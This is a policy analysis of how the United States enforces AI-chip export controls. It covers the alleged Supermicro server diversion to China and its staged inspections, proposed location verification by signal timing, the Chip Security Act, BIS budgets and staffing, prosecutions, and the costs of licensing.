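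At the site, the officer counts the machines, compares their serial numbers with a list from the seller or the licence file, and asks who uses them. If the check fails or is inconclusive, BIS can put the company on a watch list, deny it export privileges or start a criminal case, according to a House bill on Congress.wiki.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, although BIS processes about 30,500 licence applications a year. Export control officers stationed at American embassies and consulates made about 88% of the 1,840 checks.

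There were 11 such officers as of 2025, according to another bill summary on Congress.wiki. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New era for export enforcement likely to endure, official says* also gives 11, in nine locations, including a new post in Taiwan. That averages about 147 checks per officer for the year, or nearly three a week, in addition to their work with foreign governments and companies. The bill would place at least 20 officers abroad. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026 but does not say how many work overseas.

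Other American officials make the remaining checks, including staff of the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in a review of firearms exports that BIS lacked the guidance it needed to be confident that these staff were qualified and impartial.

BIS does not seem to publish the share of checks that concern AI chips. It is probably small, because the same officers follow up sales of many other goods. The convictions in the annual report involve guns for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and a machine tool for Russia. If a tenth of the checks concerned AI chips, there would have been about 184 worldwide. Congress now requires BIS to report yearly on end-use checks, according to Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025), but the reports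 cover organisations on restricted lists, which would not include a new front company.

### The Supermicro servers

The best-documented attempt to deceive inspectors is described in the charges against three people connected to Supermicro. Wally Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Steven Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The account below comes mainly from their March 2026 indictment, and it remains an allegation against Liaw and Chang.

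According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1" in the indictment) to order servers as if for its own use. The servers reached Company-1 through Taiwan, and a logistics firm then sent them to China in unmarked boxes. Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, of which at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

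As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to the summary of the indictment in Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-centre space, and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

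In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the team had counted non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines and that the real servers were already in China. One auditor allegedly did not attend the count. According to KION, a Californian television station, he was off-site enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, and Sun sent him photographs and videos of the staged machines.

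Even if all 2,107 servers counted in the audit had been real, they would have made up only a quarter of what Company-1 bought over the two years, by value. At $320,000 each, roughly the price of a server with eight H100s, they would have been worth about $670 million. The audit may have covered only some of the orders. If it was meant to cover all of them, this calculation would have shown that most of the hardware was missing.

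Four months later the Commerce Department arranged its own post-shipment verification. On 18 December, the day before the visit, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies. They allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach others, then repacked the dummies in Supermicro's boxes. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

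The Justice Department has not stated whether the officer believed him. Investigators may already have suspected Company-1, since prosecutors had the footage and filed charges within three months. The visit did lead the conspirators to create evidence against themselves. But it took place seven months after the largest known shipments, and the Justice Department does not mention any recovered servers in its account.

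Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy, including one to violate export controls and one to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November, but news organisations had reported the plea a month earlier. The agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. The export-control conspiracy alone carries up to 20 years in prison, according to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

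Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed roughly as prosecutors describe it. But by pleading guilty to four conspiracy counts, Sun did not admit every detail in the indictment, and the plea does not establish what Liaw did.

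### Inspections that are harder to fool

Serial-number stickers were the easiest part of the inspection to fake, because anyone with a label printer can copy them. A working server also stores serial numbers electronically, and software can identify its chips. An inspector who plugs the machine in can compare those numbers with the maker's records. A replica with no working chips would fail this check immediately.

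Inspectors could test a random sample instead of every machine. If a tenth of the 2,107 servers had been dummies, a random sample of 30 would have included at least one about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If all of them were dummies, as prosecutors allege, one test would have been enough. Unpacking and starting 30 servers of 130 kilograms each might take two technicians a day or two, a small cost compared with a purchase of several hundred million dollars. The inspector has to pick the machines, because a buyer who picks them could keep 30 real servers to pass the test.

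Advance notice gave Sun time to prepare. He would have found it much harder to stage a visit with an hour's notice, but American officers can rarely inspect at such short notice abroad. A seller can do so if its contract lets it inspect at any time and stop deliveries when the buyer refuses. When an officer has to give notice, he can still hold back the list of serial numbers until he arrives. The hair dryer suggests that the brokers knew which numbers the officer would look for, or at least had a list of what Company-1 was supposed to own.

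The same dummies were allegedly used in both inspections, so comparing records might also have exposed them. If Supermicro's auditors had photographed each machine in August and given the pictures to BIS, the officer could have looked for scratches or dents that reappeared in December under a different serial number. Tamper-evident seals would be more reliable than photographs. Inspecting several warehouses on the same day can also prevent a buyer from moving one set of servers between them.

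Independent auditors matter as much as better tests. Chang's job depended on sales, and he allegedly influenced who carried out the audit and what the auditors saw. A compliance department could choose auditors at random, change them each time and forbid them to accept anything from the buyer. It could also refuse photographs that the buyer took. None of this costs much, but it requires that executives cannot overrule the compliance staff.

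Keeping the servers in storage should have raised doubts. AI servers lose value quickly as new models come out, so an honest cloud company has little reason to leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth in boxes. At full load, 2,107 eight-chip servers would draw about 21 megawatts, which an auditor could check against the electricity meter. A seller could stop further deliveries to any buyer who had not installed its last order within, say, three months. This would sometimes hurt honest buyers whose buildings were late, but they would have little use for more servers until the buildings were ready.

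### How location verification works

Location verification replaces most visits with a timed message. It depends on a secret key, a long number that the manufacturer stores inside each chip so that it is very hard to read out. Nvidia's data-centre chips have had such keys since the H100 so that customers can confirm their hardware is genuine.

Suppose Nvidia runs a timing server in Singapore and wants to check a chip registered to a data centre in Johor. The server sends the chip a random number it has never used before. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back. The server then checks the signature against the matching public key, which Nvidia recorded at the factory. A replica cannot produce the right signature because it lacks the secret key, and a recording of an earlier reply fails because the random number has changed.

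The timing server also measures how long the reply took. If the whole exchange lasted a time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even over a radio link, where signals travel at the full speed of light (300 kilometres per millisecond), a 4-millisecond reply could not have come from more than 600 kilometres away.

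| Time until the reply reaches Singapore | Greatest distance by fibre | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | Singapore, Johor or nearby islands |
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | Also Kuala Lumpur or eastern Sumatra |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Also southern China |
| No reply | No limit | Anywhere, and possibly switched off |

A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than these limits allow, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy. Leaving a small computer in Johor to forward the messages would not help the smuggler, because the signal would still have to travel to the chip that holds the key in Shenzhen and back.

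The method works best with timing servers within a few hundred kilometres of each approved site, and with chips that answer quickly. If a chip in Johor took 20 milliseconds to compute its signature, its reply would take about 21 milliseconds. The timing would then show only that the chip was within 2,100 kilometres of the timing server, a range that just reaches the Chinese island of Hainan. Designers can keep the signing time out of the measurement by timing a short exchange and having the chip sign a record of it afterwards.

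### When a chip does not reply

Smugglers can keep the servers off the internet or block the messages used to verify their location. Location verification will therefore usually show that a diverted machine has gone missing from Johor, but not that it is in Shenzhen. That may be enough to start an investigation, but legitimate servers also stop replying when they break, lose power or are moved to another building. Some data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security.

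False alarms could overwhelm BIS. If, hypothetically, Southeast Asia had 100,000 controlled servers and 1% of them stopped replying in an average month, BIS would receive 1,000 alarms a month. It made only 1,840 end-use checks in a whole year, across all goods and countries. Almost any realistic failure rate would produce too many alarms for officers to investigate each one in person.

Most alarms would not need a visit, because the operator could reconnect the machine within a few days or show a repair record. Breakdowns also tend to be scattered across sites and dates, whereas diverted servers disappear together. If 300 servers at one address stop replying in the same week and are still offline a month later, an officer has a good reason to go there. A smuggler could avoid this pattern by removing a few machines at a time, but that would take longer, and he would have to keep paying for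 the site.

Tampering is a more serious threat to the method. Someone who extracted a chip's key could have another device in Johor respond in its place. How much this matters depends on what it costs to extract each key. If each one takes expensive laboratory work, the cost may use up most of the smuggler's profit, which was about $10,000 a chip in the order CNAS describes. But a single software flaw that exposed the keys of every chip of the same model could make the whole system fail until the designer fixed it. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well current chips would resist tampering by a well-funded smuggler who has them.

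Honest customers also object to sending regular messages, which reveal to an American company where their computers are and when they are running. Customers may suspect that the messages carry more than that. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. A system that sent only a signed reply, through software that customers could read, would reveal fairly little. Customers would still have to let their most valuable machines contact an outside server, so a seller would need their consent in the contract.

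### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Fleet Intelligence, the Nvidia software that Huang mentioned to senators, could help find missing hardware after delivery. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional program that data-centre operators install to monitor the condition and location of their own chips.

A smuggler will not install an optional program. But a seller could require it for large orders, and a buyer's refusal would then be a warning sign before any hardware shipped. The seller would also have a record from the first weeks of operation, and could ask questions if the machines never reported. In the Supermicro case, it would have been hard to explain why thousands of servers had never been switched on.

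The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia was apparently more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster recalled that the company's staff said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and has nothing from Nvidia in writing, but Fleet Intelligence makes his account easier to believe. The association's claim that the technology is untested is stronger than its claim that it may be infeasible.

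Accounts of the bill's status differ mainly because they describe it at different times. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. In November, negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 8 December that the House's defence bill now included it and that Congress was on track to pass the measure within days. It was not yet law on that date, so exporters did not have to comply with it.

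The committee's version is also less demanding than the debate about tracking suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that it lets the Commerce Department choose among several "chip security mechanisms", one of which is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The department could therefore satisfy the law without requiring any chip to report its location. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can prepare. An annual count of boxes and labels might meet the bill's wording, but the Supermicro allegations support Rehman's argument, since Sun is accused of staging that kind of inspection.

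The committee's text gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so a law signed in December 2026 might have no effect on sales until December 2027. It also requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. The department could read that as permission to accept whatever sellers already do. The final text may differ on any of these points.

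People who favour early enforcement and people who favour later checks both have reasons to support location verification. The designer has to put the key in the chip at the factory, and the seller has to record the approved site and obtain the buyer's consent before releasing the goods. A front company that plans to ship the servers elsewhere within weeks may then decide not to order them. After delivery, the same system can catch buyers who only later decide to resell.

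The scheme will help much less with hardware already abroad. Chips with a suitable key could join it through a software update, but only if their owners install the update, and those who have already sold their servers to China will not. For those machines, investigators still need sales records, informers and visits in which somebody turns the servers on.

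## Where limited money and legal authority achieve most

Nvidia's software or a server maker's audit may show that hardware is missing, but an agency still has to investigate, mainly BIS in the case of American controls. Sellers pay for due diligence, and exporters and honest buyers bear the cost when a licence application delays an order. BIS pays for investigations and end-use checks, while hub governments pay for inspections that may slow their own trade. A plan to reduce diversion therefore has to decide who will pay as well as which stage to strengthen.

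### What BIS has to spend

BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, according to testimony by BIS head Kessler (2026) in *FY27 BIS Budget*. Burnham's CyberScoop article gives the same budget figure for 2025, apparently a year too early.

| Fiscal year | All of BIS | Enforcement unit | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | $191 million | $86 million | 247 |
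| 2026, enacted | $235 million | $122 million | 299 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million | 669 |

The 2024 figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* (2025), and the 2026 total comes from the House Appropriations Committee. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) implies that BIS as a whole got $191 million again in 2025, so its enforcement unit probably had about $86 million that year.

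The 2026 budget became law on 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft bill dated 12 November, would give BIS $414 million for 2027. Congress had apparently not passed a 2027 budget by early December, so the 2026 figures are the latest in law.

The known smuggling cases involve much larger sums than these budgets. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, totals four prosecutions at about $974 million. This total is rough because it counts only the $510 million of Supermicro servers said to have reached China and, for the Tampa case, counts payments instead of the value of the chips. Including all $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro allegations would raise it to nearly $3 billion. BIS's enforcement budget is about an eighth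 of the first total and 4% of the second.

These ratios are a poor guide to how much more BIS needs. The cases cover several years, and other agencies share the work. In the Houston case, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations worked alongside BIS, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. But BIS has to police much more than chips. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* noted in 2024 that semiconductors were one of hundreds of technologies the agency covered. The same essay says The Information found at least eight chip-smuggling networks, each with deals worth over $100 million.

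Workload is a better measure. In its 2026 request, BIS reported that agents handled an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each. An agent who works 1,800 hours a year would therefore have an average of 40 hours for each case or lead. That is about enough time to visit a shared office in Colorado and learn that nobody there knows the exporter, but far too little to trace payments through two Malaysian shipping companies. Agents presumably neglect most of their leads to make time for a few big cases.

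### What one more officer could do

The 2027 request would add $179 million and 370 positions to the enforcement unit, or about $484,000 a position, the price of about twelve H100s at $40,000 each. The servers Malaysia seized in October 2026 were worth $12.2 million, about as much as 25 such positions would cost for a year. An officer at any stage could therefore stop hardware worth more than his position costs by contributing to one seizure of that size every few years. But smugglers may replace the hardware they lose, and some officers would never contribute to a seizure.

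At the procurement stage, one officer could audit all 18 of Nvidia's authorised resellers in Japan twice a year if each audit took a week, though each reseller would have to agree or its supplier would have to require it. An analyst could cover more buyers by combining sales reports from several sellers, because the sellers would already have paid to collect the information.

One or two analysts might cover the departure stage for the whole United States, because a computer can flag most declarations that lack a licence required by the November rule. Ten more analysts would add little, since front companies with valid licences would still get through.

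An American officer posted to a transit hub cannot open a crate, but can tell local customs which serial numbers to look for. Malaysian officers could act on such a tip the same day under the country's permit rule, but it might achieve nothing in a hub without such a rule.

The value of a post-delivery visit depends on how the officer chooses the site. BIS's officers abroad averaged about 147 checks each in 2025. If 2% of AI data centres had sent their servers elsewhere, an officer who visited 147 centres at random would visit about three of the offenders. If tips and missing location reports led the officer to sites where the rate was 20%, the number would be about 29. Both percentages are invented, but the comparison suggests that BIS should spend money on finding leads before it spends much more on visits.

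According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS has requested 290 more agents and 40 more export control officers abroad, but only 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases. Kessler testified that BIS already has more good leads than it can follow, and if so, more agents make sense. The number of officials abroad has also grown quickly. Axios (2025) reported 12 export control officers in June 2025, and a year later Kessler said 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas and asked for 65.

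Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, Roll Call (2026) reports. Average penalties per enforcement position support his claim. By Kessler's figures, BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, or more than $1 million per position, but most of the money comes from a few settlements with big companies. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, and Cadence paid $95 million over chip design software.

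Fines of that size give large sellers a strong reason to check their customers. But the amount collected in fines is a bad way to judge agents who work on chip smuggling, because a shell company has no money to pay. An agency that had to cover its costs from fines would pursue established exporters and ignore shell companies such as Janford Realtor.

### Authority abroad

The evidence needed to act increases as the hardware moves from seller to buyer. A seller can refuse an order on a hunch. An American customs officer needs a reason to detain a shipment, such as a missing licence, and a prosecutor needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The servers have usually gone by the time prosecutors have enough proof for a trial.

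American agents can seize goods, work undercover and make arrests in the United States, but abroad they need the host government's consent even to count servers. In the Supermicro prosecution, Willy Sun, who pleaded guilty, is under home detention in New York, but Steven Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large, EconoTimes reports. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan.

BIS's strongest power abroad is to put a company on the Entity List, which cuts off its future supplies. Neither a listing nor a fine does much to a front company that has already made its last purchase.

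Hub governments have full authority over the goods but less reason to use it. If Malaysia stops a server on its way to Shenzhen, the security benefit goes mainly to the United States, while Malaysia pays the officers and risks losing business to another airport. Delays also cost honest shippers money. If AI servers lose a quarter of their value each year, 30 days in a warehouse would cost the owner of a $12.2 million load about $250,000. Malaysia's 30-day notice would cost less if shippers could file it while a factory was still building the servers.

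The November licence rule may give hubs a better reason to help with enforcement. Malaysian data centres now need BIS's approval for most controlled servers, so BIS could process applications faster for countries that inspect exports and share customs records. Malaysia's own industry would then benefit from its government's help. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion, but does not seem to have offered faster licensing to those that cooperate.

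### Proving what people knew

In *Nvidia Chips, China, and What Prosecutors Have to Prove* (2026), Nate Charles, a former federal export-control prosecutor, lists the questions he would ask about an alleged diversion: what was shipped, which regulations applied at the time, whether the shipment needed a licence, and what the people who arranged it knew. Prosecutors can usually answer the first three from documents. Knowledge is harder to prove, since a seller can claim that the buyer fooled him.

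Messages between smugglers are often the best evidence. In the California case involving Thai companies, Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly told Matthew Kelly, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." When Kelly replied that they had already shared the details, Zheng allegedly wrote that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them, according to Fortune (2026). The exchange is now in the court record. Without it, prosecutors would have had forged certificates but little evidence of who knew they were false.

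Charles also describes an indictment of 8 December 2026 that alleges three people conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Neither Nvidia nor Jensen Huang is a defendant. Prosecutors have now brought to court allegations that had mostly been left to journalists and congressional hearings, but they did so almost a year and a half after Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed.

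Courts can also reject evidence. EconoTimes reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one of five American chip-smuggling prosecutions, but does not identify the case or give the reason. The best-documented dispute over evidence, in the Houston prosecution of Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, concerned disclosure rather than exclusion.

In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the Justice Department to give the defence in a chip-smuggling case unpublished White House papers on the decision to let Nvidia sell some chips to China. One defendant's lawyers argued that the papers might help prove his innocence. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported that Hoyt had indicated he might dismiss the case if prosecutors refused. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that he withdrew the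 demand on 15 June and delayed the trial.

Hours after the Justice Department announced the charges in December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could ship H200s to approved Chinese customers. Prosecutors answer, soundly as a matter of law, that the alleged exports had no licence at the time. Jurors may still wonder why the government wants to imprison people for selling chips it has since agreed to let Nvidia sell. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the Justice Department, suggested calling a licensing officer as a witness to explain that the president's comments had not changed the policy in force at the time. BIS's 2027 budget request includes 38 engineers who could serve as technical witnesses.

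### Where buyers went when controls tightened

Russia is the best-known example of displacement on a national scale. The United States and its allies restricted sales of electronics to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Direct sales fell sharply, but traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates took over much of the business. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute put Russia's imports of electronics and other goods used on the battlefield at $8.77 billion for January to October 2023, only about 10% below the level before the invasion.

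Russia still got a great deal of what it wanted, but the controls probably reduced the quantity it bought by more than 10%, because Russian buyers had to pay intermediaries. If prices rose by 40%, for example, a 10% fall in value would mean a 36% fall in quantity (0.9 / 1.4 = 0.64).

Experience with export controls on Russia is more relevant to transit hubs than to sellers. Many of the parts in Russian missiles and drones are ordinary components that thousands of distributors stock, so a trader refused in Germany could buy from someone in Shenzhen. A buyer of 500 AI servers has far fewer sellers to choose from. But both kinds of goods can go through Dubai as easily as through Istanbul, so smugglers could probably reroute AI servers through new hubs as quickly as Russia's suppliers rerouted parts.

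Evidence of displacement in the chip trade comes from individual cases. Alan Hao Hsu switched to warehouses around New York after agents detained his shipment in Atlanta, and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried again through a second Thai company within months of the first failed order. Both adapted without leaving the United States or finding a new kind of supplier.

No one seems to have published a comparison of chip routes before and after Malaysia introduced its permit rule in July 2025. The syndicate that Malaysian customs suspects of both 2026 shipments apparently kept using Kuala Lumpur's airport. Many of the shipments that C4ADS found going through Vietnam and India may have predated the rule. The American licence rule of November 2026 is only a few weeks old. China's customs data over the next year could help test for displacement. If recorded server imports from Malaysia fell while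 those from Vietnam, India or another hub rose by a similar amount, displacement would be the likely explanation.

Early controls can also lead buyers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could generally rent them in a foreign data centre without breaking US export controls. Blocking a sale might therefore have reduced China's computing power by less than the blocked chips would have provided. It is unknown how much Chinese companies rented because they could not buy.

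The new rule limits the renting of advanced chips by Chinese-headquartered customers. Companies now need a licence to supply such chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide one of these customers with a total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A customer might try to stay below it by renting 700 from each of several data centres. The requirement also applies only if the supplier knows who the customer is, and a customer can use a front company to hide its identity from a cloud provider as well as from a server maker.

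Chinese buyers were less able to switch to non-American chip designers, at least in the early years. CSIS reported in 2024 that American companies had designed more than 90% of the AI chips in Chinese data centres. Chinese designers have since had more time to catch up, and the Chinese government has pressed firms to buy from them. As their chips improve, refusing an order in Malaysia will do less to hold back the Chinese customer behind it.

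### What licensing costs honest buyers

Exporters complain that BIS is adding enforcement staff but not staff to help companies comply. A commentary on the legal website Mondaq objects that BIS's explanation of its 2027 budget request does not address licensing, outreach or guidance. Powers (2026) likewise writes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department emphasises enforcement while engaging less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that official training has slowed as penalties have risen.

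The complaint seems fair. BIS did ask for 38 engineers for its licensing unit, but Kessler said their job was to support enforcement. Small resellers that break the rules through ignorance need training more than larger fines.

Delay probably costs more than paperwork. Suppose there are 1,000 orders worth $10 million each, and 20 are false. If licensing delays every order by 60 days, and servers lose a quarter of their value each year, each honest buyer loses about $400,000. The 980 honest buyers together lose about $400 million. If licensing officers catch half of the false orders, honest buyers lose about $40 million for each one stopped, which is four times the order's price.

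If 100 of the 1,000 orders are false, the cost falls to about $7 million for each one stopped. These figures are invented, but they support requiring licences where diversion is common and count against it elsewhere. BIS can reply that it did roughly this in November, when it limited the new requirement to five high-risk countries, and that the harm from a diverted server may be much greater than its price. Kessler defends tougher enforcement by arguing that too many companies used to treat export controls as a cost of doing business.

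Faster licensing would answer part of the objection without weakening the controls. Deciding on a $10 million order one week earlier would save the buyer about $48,000. A licensing officer who saved a week on each of 100 such orders would therefore save honest buyers almost $5 million a year, ten times what an enforcement position costs. The officer would also have time to call the data centre. Hiring licensing staff may be one of the few measures that exporters and supporters of upstream enforcement could both accept.

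### The four stages compared

The table assumes a large order of AI servers, not gaming cards or loose chips.

| Stage | Evidence available | Who can act | Main way of failing | Who pays | How a smuggler adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The buyer's owners, history, site and payments | The seller, and BIS if the sale needs a licence | The buyer has a convincing story or help from an insider | Sellers, and honest buyers through delay | Tries another seller, a new front company or smaller orders |
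| Departure | The declaration, any licence and the goods | BIS and customs in the United States, or customs in another exporting country | A genuine licence or truthful description hides a false end user | The exporting country, and exporters whose goods wait | Gets a licence through a front company, mislabels the goods or ships from another country |
| Transit | New shipping papers, the goods and sometimes a permit | The hub's customs service and police | Officers have no reason to open the crate or no law that lets them hold it | The hub government and honest shippers | Changes the papers, the packaging or the hub |
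| Post-delivery | The machines, their electronic serial numbers, electricity use and location reports | The seller under its contract, BIS with the host's consent, and prosecutors | The servers have gone before anyone checks | BIS, sellers and data-centre operators | Stages the inspection, or closes the company and opens another |
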